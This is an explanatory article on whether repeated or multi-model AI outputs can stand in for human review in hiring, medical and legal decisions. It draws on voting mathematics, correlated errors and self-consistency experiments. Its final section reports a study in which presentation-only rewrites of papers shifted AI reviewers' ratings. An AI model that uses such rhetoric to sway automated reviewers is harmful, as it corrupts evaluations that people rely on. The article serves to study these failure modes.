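# Can repeated AI outputs replace human review in high-stakes decisions?

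## What repeated AI outputs and human review are each meant to catch

Employers, hospitals and law offices use large language models, AI systems that read and write text, for advice on decisions about people, such as a score for a job applicant, a suggested diagnosis, or an opinion on whether a claim is worth filing. Software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides is called *automated decision support*. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses such a tool to screen child-welfare calls, and the county stresses that its supervisors keep full discretion over each call (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). Such advice is sometimes wrong, so whoever acts on it needs a way to check it first. They can consult AI again and see whether the answers agree, or have a person look at the case.

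Suppose an employer has 65 applications for a post as finance director and time to interview five people. A language model scores each CV out of 100 and recommends rejecting an applicant who would have made the shortlist if someone had read her CV carefully. The employer does not know this. It could give her CV to the same model four more times and take a *majority vote*, which is the answer that most of the runs give. A *run* is one output, generated without access to the earlier ones. The employer could also give the CV to a *panel* of several different models and take the majority vote among those, or have a recruiter read it.

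Asking a model to score the same CV again might well change an applicant's result. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) had several models score 572 CVs seven times, with identical wording each time. Each job had a pool of 41 to 65 CVs, and the five with the highest average score formed its reference shortlist. A single run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna left out 30% of the shortlisted CVs on average, and a single run of the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. Ties at the cut-off explain part of this, but they still affect which applicants are shortlisted.

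### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next piece, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one piece at random according to those probabilities. This draw is called sampling. A setting named temperature controls how much chance enters into it. As Pozo Ramos explains in *temperature*, a programming-reference entry, the software divides every score by the temperature before the conversion, so that a piece with score $z_i$ has probability

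$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the model could choose only between "reject" and "interview", with scores of 2 and 1, it would write "reject" 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. In practice, the model often writes out long reasoning before its verdict, and a different random choice early on can change everything that follows.

At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring piece of text, so repeated answers should be identical, but they often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers asked one model for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 pieces. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".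 The engineers traced the cause to server load. The number of requests that a server handles together changes the order in which it adds up numbers, which changes the rounding. Once they fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

An employer that rents a model over the internet can rarely do this, and often cannot change the temperature either. According to Pozo Ramos, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Ul Haq and colleagues could not change the temperature on the GPT-6 models with reasoning switched on.

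A model that scores candidates consistently may still give an employer poor advice. Laya, a small open model in the hiring test, gave exactly the same scores in all seven runs. But on a separate set of CVs with known labels, it could hardly tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, scoring 0.520 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

### Random and systematic error

Two kinds of error can occur here. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably.

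Either could explain the applicant's rejection. If her score is usually just above the cut-off and the first run happened to fall below it, four more runs would probably put her back on the shortlist. But if the model marks her down because of her CV's layout, the other runs will tend to do the same, since the layout is the same each time, and the majority vote will confirm the mistake. Layout can matter this much, at least for small models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates when the same qualifications were presented differently.

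**Separate runs are therefore not independent in their errors.** It is easy to suppose that they are, because nothing in the first run influences the second. Independent errors require something more: that knowing one output is wrong says nothing about whether another is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both senses of independence. They put 529 estimation questions to 15 open models, about 350 times per question and model, and split the error of each answer into three parts:

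$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is its additional average error on question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the error specific to answer $k$. This last part behaved like random noise. After subtracting the average error on a question within each batch of answers, the researchers found almost no correlation between one answer and the next (from −0.010 to 0.032, depending on the model). Across questions, though, the full errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and a model that once gave a far too high answer to a question nearly always answered it too high.

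Averaging can remove only the error that varies by luck from run to run. If $A$ is the variance of $c_j$ across questions and $B$ is the average variance of $u_{jk}$ within a question, the mean of $N$ answers has an expected squared error of $\mu^2 + A + B/N$. More runs shrink only the last term. Combining thirty answers cut the typical model's error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the cut would have been 74 to 79%.

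These were small models by current standards, with their reasoning modes off, and guessing a quantity is not much like judging a CV. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) is a closer parallel. In that study, GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 titles and abstracts twice under the same instructions, keeping those that might belong in a literature review. Of the 316 records that proved eligible, the first run missed 55 and the second missed 54. Both runs missed 40 of the same records, whereas independent misses would have overlapped on about nine. Only one run missed each of the other 29, and these random misses are the ones a second run can rescue.

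Two human screenings of the same records, one by the lead reviewer and one by four assistants who divided them up, did no better individually. They missed 54 and 56 eligible records, but only six of those misses were shared. The comparison is biased in favor of the human reviewers, because the team verified eligibility only for records that at least one of four screenings had kept, including both human ones, and the lead reviewer also made the final judgments. Still, the gap between 40 shared misses and six is wide, and it suggests that a second reader who makes different mistakes can be much more useful than a second run.

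Repeated runs can agree almost perfectly and still leave considerable error. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not statistically significantly improve representation of the worst-served group. A panel of different models tends to agree less. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models gave differing final judgments on 39% of résumés. An employer can treat such a split as a warning that somebody should look at the file, but can't tell from the split alone which model is right. Models with similar training may also be wrong together.

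### What a person can add

*Human review* means that a person examines the evidence in a case and has the power to change the result. *Human sign-off* is a rule that a decision takes effect only after a named person approves it. Data protection law has its own definitions. An organisation can have one without the other. A recruiter who approves 200 recommended rejections in one morning without opening a file has signed off on them but has not reviewed them. A colleague who reads the files a week after the rejection emails went out, and can still reinstate people, is reviewing the rejections, but they took effect without her sign-off.

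*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human reviewer, and stresses that several have nothing to do with accuracy. Human review most clearly improves accuracy when the reviewer has evidence that the software lacked. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of emergency-room triage, where a nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating even if nobody has entered it in the record. In the hiring case, a recruiter could call a former employer or ask the applicant about a gap in her career. Repeated runs on the same CV can't supply that information. A recruiter who reads only the CV, against the same checklist, adds a different reader's judgment but no new evidence.

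Authority to depart from a rule is harder to classify. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the doctor should adjust the estimate to make it more accurate. A recruiter might also waive a ten-year experience requirement for someone who spent three of those years caring for a parent. In that case the model applied the rule correctly, but the recruiter decided that the rule should not govern this case. That is a contestable judgment about fairness, because too many exceptions destroy the benefit of treating like cases alike.

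Answerability to the person affected is separate from accuracy. A rejected applicant can ask a named recruiter for reasons, dispute them, and hold the recruiter or the firm responsible. This would have some value even if recruiters erred as often as the model. A study in which a model outperforms human reviewers therefore weakens the case for review as a way to catch mistakes, but does not affect the case based on answerability. Likewise, an employer cannot cite dignity or accountability to defend a review as a safeguard against error if it catches no errors.

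### Decisions that cannot be undone

An *irreversible decision* is one whose harm cannot be undone, or can be undone only with great difficulty, once it takes effect. An employer can reconsider a rejected job applicant, but that post is gone once another candidate has signed the contract. A hospital that relied on a model's reading of a scan as clear can correct the report a year later, but a missed cancer may have spread by then. If a legal adviser trusts a model's prediction that an appeal will fail and changes her mind after the filing deadline, the court may refuse to hear the appeal, however strong it is.

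In each of these cases, the institution can correct its record long after the person has lost what mattered to them. Something similar happened in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an automated system, MIDAS, that accused benefit claimants of fraud. Crootof and colleagues describe how it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check and, when no reply came, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved at any stage. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The state reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million, but the money came too late for claimants who had missed rent in the meantime.

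The timing of a check matters as much as its quality. Later review or an appeal can correct a reversible decision, but an irreversible one has to be checked before it takes effect. The case for human sign-off is strongest in these irreversible cases, though this is also where it causes the most delay.

### The case for each check

Repeated runs are very cheap. At the prices that Ul Haq and colleagues report, five runs on all 65 CVs would cost about 26 cents with GPT-6 Luna and a little over three dollars with GPT-6.1 Sol. By comparison, the lead reviewer in the literature study needed almost 20 hours to screen 1,131 abstracts, and software does not get tired. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) sets out the sound logic behind voting before criticising it. An uncertain model scatters its answers, so agreement counts as evidence that the answer is right.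 According to a well-known theorem, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right, provided that each vote is better than chance and the errors are independent. CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends panels on these grounds, with either a majority rule or a requirement for unanimity, and lets an operator step in to make the final decision.

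Human reviewers are slow and also make mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates human approval of every decision as the strongest form of control and the slowest, and warns that at high volume it turns into rubber-stamping. Reviewers also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong even when a human reviewer took part, which is far better than the 93% without one but still poor.

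Agreement between repeated outputs may reflect only a shared mistake. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, states that the same model with the same prompt repeats its systematic errors whatever the random seed. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research group Gradient Institute, extends the concern to panels whose members have similar training, and adds that a common failure looks the same to an operator as successful corroboration. Five matching rejections would then leave the employer more confident in a bad decision than one rejection did.

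In the hiring test, GPT-6.1 Sol rarely changed its verdict on whether a CV fitted the job, with only 1.7% of its labels differing from the one it usually gave that CV. On a separate set of labelled CVs, it rejected 54% of the candidates marked as suitable. The two sets differ, and some of the labels may be wrong, but such small variation can hardly explain why it rejected so many suitable candidates. Asking the model four more times would probably reverse few of those rejections. A recruiter might reverse more if she works from the candidate's file rather than the model's score, but only experiments on people can show how often reviewers do that.

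## The mathematics of majority voting when errors are shared

The case for asking a model five times instead of once rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose that a group decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of which is correct. The modern version of the theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right increases as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

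If each vote is right with probability $p$, the majority of $N$ independent votes is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{N-k}$$

If five votes are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability of exactly three wrong votes is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, since there are ten ways to choose which three are wrong. Four wrong votes add 0.045% and five add 0.001%, so the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases, compared with 10% for a single vote. With nine such votes, the majority is wrong in about 0.09% of cases.

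Even when errors are independent, majority voting can reduce accuracy. If each vote is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a larger group does worse still. If a model that is right 95% of the time votes alongside two that are right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 89% of the time, so the employer would do better to ignore the two weaker models.

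The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There usually is one when the question is whether a legal claim was filed too late. But whether an applicant belongs on a shortlist depends on what the employer is looking for, and if the employer has not decided that, it is unclear what would make a vote right or wrong.

### Correlated votes

Independence is the condition that usually fails, and not only when one model is run repeatedly. Voters who never communicate may still rely on the same evidence and methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how such common causes make their votes right or wrong together. Even different models on a panel work from the same CV and instructions.

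To see what this does to a vote, write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single vote then has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two votes, which is the same number as their error correlation. Each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. The variance of the average of $N$ votes is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)r\bigr]$$

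As votes accumulate, the variance shrinks towards zero if $r$ is zero, but levels off at $r\,p(1-p)$ if $r$ is positive, after which further votes barely change it.

The number of *effective votes* is the number of independent votes whose average would have this same variance. Setting $p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the expression above gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/r$. The formula comes from survey statistics, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of language models. The limit is severe even at moderate correlations:

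| Error correlation | Effective votes from 5 | Effective votes from 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič's small models belong in the bottom row, so by this measure no number of runs could equal more than 1.1 independent votes.

The formula for effective votes describes the spread of the average vote, but a majority decision depends only on which side of one half that average falls. The number of effective votes is therefore not a measure of accuracy, and five votes equivalent to two effective votes need not be about as accurate as two independent ones.

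Two hypothetical models are each right 90% of the time. The first is always right on three quarters of cases and wrong in 40% of runs on the rest. The second is wrong in every run on one case in 28, and in one run out of 15 on all the others. For both models, two runs are wrong together in 4% of cases, so the error correlation is one third and five runs count as 2.1 effective votes. But a five-run majority is wrong in 7.9% of cases with the first model and 3.8% with the second. With 101 runs, the majority is wrong in about 0.5% of cases with the first model and still wrong in 3.6% with the second. An employer that knew only the accuracy and the number of effective votes could not tell which model it had.

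### When the model is usually wrong

These two models differ in how often they are wrong in more than half of their runs on a given case. This never happens with the first model, but it happens with the second on one case in 28, and voting cannot correct those errors however many runs are added.

A less extreme example, again with made-up figures, also uses a model that is right 90% of the time on average. In 6% of cases, something misleads the model, perhaps an unusual career path or a rare disease, and it errs in 95% of its runs. In the other 94% of cases, it errs in about 4.6% of its runs. Within each case, the runs are independent.

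Out of 1,000 cases, a single run gets about 100 wrong, made up of 57 of the 60 misleading cases and 43 of the other 940. Taking the majority of five runs cuts errors on the other cases from 43 to about one, but raises errors on the misleading cases from 57 to almost 60. The majority is therefore wrong in about 6.1% of cases, seven times the 0.9% expected if errors were independent.

| Runs | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, this model | Majority wrong, misleading cases only |
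|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 6.1% | 99.88% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 6.01% | 99.98% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 6.00% | 99.997% |

The last column shows Condorcet's theorem in reverse. On a misleading case, each run has a 5% chance of being right, so as the number of runs grows, the share of right answers settles near 5% and the chance of a correct majority approaches zero. A majority vote is therefore less likely to be right on these cases than a single run.

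Shared errors affect unanimous verdicts even more. If the errors were independent, all five runs would agree in 59% of cases, and the agreed answer would be wrong about 0.002% of the time. With this model, they agree in 79% of cases, and the agreed answer is wrong about 5.9% of the time. Real panels can fall short in a similar way. On one language test, Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent votes.

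In this example, misleading cases produce split votes only slightly more often than other cases do. The runs are unanimous on 77% of the misleading cases and 79% of the others, because the model is about as consistent when it is wrong as when it is right. If the employer sent every split vote to a recruiter, she would get about 210 of 1,000 files, including only 14 of the 61 in which the majority was wrong. In the other 47, all five runs would have agreed on the wrong answer.

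How serious this is in practice depends on how many cases mislead a model and how strongly, which only experiments can establish. If a model erred in just 60% of its runs on the difficult cases, its runs would disagree far more often, and voting could substantially raise its error rate. Suppose it errs that often on a tenth of cases and never on the rest. A single run is then wrong 6% of the time, a majority of five runs 6.8%, and a majority of 101 almost 10%.

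### The precedent from software engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. From the late 1970s, some proposed N-version programming for systems that must not fail. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. The engineers hoped that different programs would contain different mistakes, as people now hope with repeated AI runs.

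Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, worked out what happens if some inputs are harder than others. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programmers who might have been hired whose program would fail on it. If $N$ programs come from programmers chosen at random, and the system fails when most of them do, the average probability of failure is

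$$P_N = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,\theta(x)^k\,\bigl(1-\theta(x)\bigr)^{N-k}\right]$$

This is Condorcet's calculation done separately for each input and then averaged. The misleading-case example uses the same formula with two levels of difficulty (95% and 4.6%) and with runs in place of programs.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs written by independently chosen programmers fail independently only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input. In their coin example, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of throws, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the condition affects both. In general, this excess is the variance of $\theta$, and dividing it by $p(1-p)$ gives the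 error correlation. For the model with the misleading cases, the correlation is 0.51, so even unlimited runs would be worth just under two effective votes.

Their paper has no data on real programs, but it shows how misleading the plausible assumption of independent errors can be. In one hypothetical example, on about 99% of inputs every program is right, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that five programs are enough to get the failure rate below one in a billion, when seventeen are needed.

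In that example, adding programs does eventually solve the problem, because no input makes a majority of programmers fail. If some inputs do, the failure rate of a very large group of programs approaches the share of such inputs (plus half the share on which exactly half the programmers fail). Eckhardt and Lee also construct a case where seven programs are better than any other number. Adding programs up to seven mostly removes scattered errors, while adding more mainly makes the widely shared errors certain.

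Philosophers later reached the same limit. They tried to preserve Condorcet's theorem by treating votes as independent given their common causes, such as the witnesses a jury heard. This makes independence plausible, but it makes the theorem's other condition, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, hard to believe, since jurors who hear a convincing liar are probably wrong more often than right. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers, allows for such cases. It requires only that cases where voters are, say, 70% likely to be right are more common than cases where they are 70% likely to be wrong. Larger groups are then still more reliable on average, but the quality of the shared evidence limits how reliable even a very large group can be.

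This also happens when difficulty varies smoothly rather than coming in two levels. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) considers true-or-false questions where each language model's chance of error depends partly on a hidden factor common to all the models and partly on its own noise. Some error remains even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining their answers. If each model is right 90% of the time and the hidden factor accounts for half of the variation, the error rate cannot fall below about 3.5%.

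A year after the NASA memorandum, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a direct test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student, before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

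Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. The gap is 100 standard deviations, which chance can't plausibly explain. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically valid, but a computer's rounding makes it give wrong answers in borderline cases. Others who checked whether three points lay on a straight line forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher cannot fully explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder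 than others, and that the faults that survive testing are disproportionately those many people make.

The result was controversial enough that the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and concluded only that a system may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests. They did not claim that voting never helps. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli added that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need.

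Each program in this experiment had a different author, so the experiment is closer to a panel than to repeated runs. Running one model five times is more like asking the same programmer five times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program so cheap that people have started experimenting with the method again.

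In their review of earlier work, Knight and Leveson describe two experiments in which the researchers counted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it. The researchers therefore could not have detected a fault that both programs shared. An employer that judges a model by how often its runs agree makes the same mistake, because it cannot detect errors that the runs share.

### The ceiling on any rule that picks among outputs

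Instead of taking a majority vote, an employer could give the better models more weight, trust whichever run reports the most confidence, or have another model choose the best-argued answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a short derivation of a limit that all these methods share.

Let $\beta$ be the shared failure rate, meaning the share of cases on which every output is wrong. On those cases, a rule that picks one of the outputs has only wrong answers to choose from. On all other cases at least one output is right, and the best conceivable rule would always find it. Therefore

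$$\text{accuracy} \le 1-\beta$$

Any such rule can therefore improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus $\beta$. If the best model in a panel is wrong on 8% of cases and all the models are simultaneously wrong on 5%, a perfect rule would lower the error rate by three percentage points.

In the example with misleading cases, all five runs are wrong 4.6% of the time, so no rule could be right more than 95.4% of the time. The majority is right 93.9% of the time. The gap of about 1.4 points comes from cases in which at least one run was right but most were wrong.

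A better selection rule can recover some of the right answers that a majority vote misses, but only when at least one output is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that finds the step where two lines of reasoning diverge and compares the arguments there, instead of counting answers. They tested it with small models on school mathematics problems for which the majority was wrong but some output was right. A majority vote scores zero on these problems by definition, while their system picked the right answer 65% of the time.

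More runs increase the chance that at least one is right, without making the majority vote more accurate. With 50 runs in the same example, all of them are wrong together in only about 0.5% of cases, but the majority is still wrong in 6%. The extra runs are useful to someone who can recognise a right answer, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. A recruiter with 50 recommendations on a candidate, 47 of them to reject, has no comparable way to check which are right.

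When every output is wrong on a yes-or-no question, they all give the same wrong answer, so no voting rule can correct the error and no disagreement reveals it. When a question has many possible answers, the outputs may all be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement at least gives a warning.

The ceiling applies if a recruiter merely chooses among the models' recommendations, but not if she reviews the case herself, since she can then reach an answer that none of the models gave.

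### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal the shared failure rate

Researchers usually describe how similar a group of models is by taking two models at a time, measuring how strongly their errors correlate, and averaging over all the pairs. It would be convenient if a low average guaranteed a low shared failure rate. Chen proves that it does not, with an example involving three models, A, B and C, each wrong half the time. In each of two scenarios, four patterns of error are equally likely:

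| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of errors | none wrong | A and B wrong | A and C wrong | B and C wrong |
| Odd number of errors | only A wrong | only B wrong | only C wrong | all wrong |

In both rows, each model is wrong in two of the four patterns, and any two models are wrong together in one. Independent errors would give the same rate (½ × ½ = ¼), so every pairwise correlation is zero. Pairwise correlations therefore can't show that all three models fail together a quarter of the time in the bottom row but never in the top row.

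The example also shows that a low shared failure rate does not guarantee an accurate majority vote. In the top row, at least one model is always right, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100%, but the majority is wrong three quarters of the time. In the bottom row, the ceiling is 75%, and the majority vote reaches it.

Real panels don't behave this neatly, but the problem also arises in less contrived cases. Suppose every model fails on a small share of questions and errors on the rest are independent. The pairwise correlation may look moderate, but as the panel grows, the shared failure rate falls no further than that small share. A standard statistical model fitted to the same pairwise figures would wrongly predict that the rate keeps falling towards zero. On one set of mathematics problems, Chen found a shared failure rate about two and a half times what such a model predicted. In 1985, Eckhardt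 and Lee had doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, because the chance of failing together varies with the input.

To find its panel's shared failure rate, an organisation therefore has to run every model on cases with known answers and count the cases that all of them get wrong. This takes many cases, because shared failures can be rare and still matter. In one of Chen's tests, at least one of the 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions, but the data were still compatible with a true shared failure rate of almost 3%.

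## Experiments that ask one model the same question many times

Most experiments with repeated runs use a method called self-consistency, which a team at Google introduced in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The user samples many responses to the same question, with enough randomness that the reasoning varies, and keeps the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it.

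The most common answer wins, even without a majority. If five runs on an arithmetic problem give 18, 18, 26, 14 and 9, the final answer is 18, although three of the five runs disagree. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, expected this to work because different correct arguments lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers.

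On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5% right with a single answer and 74.4% right with the most common of 40 answers. Most of the gains on general-knowledge questions were smaller. On StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no, the same model went from 75.3% to 81.6%. Rejecting or interviewing an applicant is also a choice between two options, so the wrong answers would all be the same instead of being split among several.

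Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability. This scored 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* later tested confidence weighting in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none beat a plain vote by more than chance could explain.

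### Smaller gains from stronger models

PaLM is obsolete, and voting has fewer errors to correct in newer models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, asking each question five times. For GPT-5, voting corrected only 18 wrong first answers, though it never made a correct one wrong. When a leading model got a question wrong, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35 to 45% of questions, and voting improved their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. Those gains are net of many new errors; for one small model, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct ones wrong.

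*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found a similar pattern in other modern models. Accuracy levelled off after a few runs and sometimes fell as more were added. The paper recommends saving the method for hard problems, but voting can lower accuracy on those too. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on difficult science questions. On most of the questions, a vote over 64 runs was less likely to be right than a single run.

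These findings are consistent with each other if voting helps mainly on questions of medium difficulty, where the model gives the right answer more often than any other but also often gives wrong ones. Those questions are hard to identify from the runs. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two indicators that take little computation, the share of runs that agreed and the model's uncertainty about each successive word, and neither identified the questions where voting would help.

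Reasoning modes, in which a model thinks at length before answering, may be part of the explanation. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* switched this mode on and off in otherwise identical models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with no fixed list of options, the models produced 43 to 65% as many distinct answers as with reasoning off. A reasoning model may well make fewer mistakes, but because those mistakes match more often, they are easier to mistake for agreement on a correct answer.

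### The errors that remain after a vote

*ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) examines the errors that voting fails to fix. In one experiment, a small open model answered each of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test 25 times. A single answer generated without random sampling was right 91.4% of the time, and the majority vote was right 94.8% of the time. The majority vote solved 45 more problems than the single answer but still got 69 wrong.

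Their main experiment used 24 runs per problem with Qwen3-4B and gave a similar result, with 72 errors left after the vote. In half of these, the right answer came second. In another 13 it came third, fourth or fifth, and in the remaining 23 it was not in the top five. So the model had often produced the right answer, but a wrong one got more votes. In one case the researchers illustrate, 18 runs agreed on a wrong answer, four gave the right one and three each gave a different wrong answer.

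Increasing the number of runs from 24 to 56 did not improve accuracy, which stayed the same for one model and fell slightly for the other two. The researchers describe the runs as collecting in a few "basins", groups of solutions that end in the same answer. A vote picks the answer from the largest basin, which is the one the model reaches most readily.

Having the model check its own work did not reliably improve accuracy. In the 25-run experiment, the model reviewed each solution and then gave a final answer. Review raised the vote's accuracy slightly, to 95.0%, but in later reruns it lowered the vote's accuracy from 94.7% to 93.1%. Even in the first experiment, review cut the accuracy of the single unsampled answer from 91.4% to 88.0% and increased the average number of different answers per problem from 2.6 to 3.0.

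Part of the problem is that the first vote left 1,250 right answers and only 69 wrong ones, so a reviewer had far more to spoil than to fix. Even if self-review had corrected half of the errors, changing 3% of the correct answers would have left fewer correct answers overall. The other part is that the reviewing model had no information that the answering model lacked. Cai and colleagues found that coherent, stable reasoning was not reliably correct.

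The information given to the model during the review also seems to matter. When the researchers gave it the full earlier solutions to 230 disputed problems and had it solve each problem afresh, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. When they gave it only the competing answers, without the reasoning, for a different set of 119 disputed problems, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 70.6%. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but one would expect these results if a persuasive wrong argument misleads the model a second time.

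The method the study is named after is much more cautious. It keeps the majority answer unless further attempts by the same model, based on different readings of the problem, favour the runner-up strongly enough. Across three models and three mathematics tests, it overturned 168 majority answers. Of these changes, 78 corrected a wrong answer, 35 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 55 replaced one wrong answer with another. The largest gain in accuracy on any test was three percentage points.

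Cai and colleagues had more success finding doubtful answers than correcting them. They trained a separate program on the model's internal signals to rank problems by risk. On the half it ranked safest, the vote was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% overall. An organisation could use such a ranking to decide which cases a person should review, but one that rents its model over the internet usually cannot access the internal signals.

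### Averaging leaves bias in place

Unlike arithmetic problems, job applications and legal arguments may be worded to win over the reader. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested how much presentation alone can change an AI reviewer's judgment. They had two models rewrite 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in various ways, with instructions to preserve the methods, results and meaning. For instance, one version might emphasize the paper's reported comparisons, and another might play them down. Five models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites.

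Emphasising the evidence raised the overall rating by an average of 0.29 points, on a scale that goes up to 10, and playing it down lowered the rating by 0.30. The chance of a rating of 6 or more, which the rubric treats as acceptable, differed by 13 percentage points between the two versions. The rewriting models had considerable freedom, so they may have changed some of the substance, although the reported results were supposed to stay the same.

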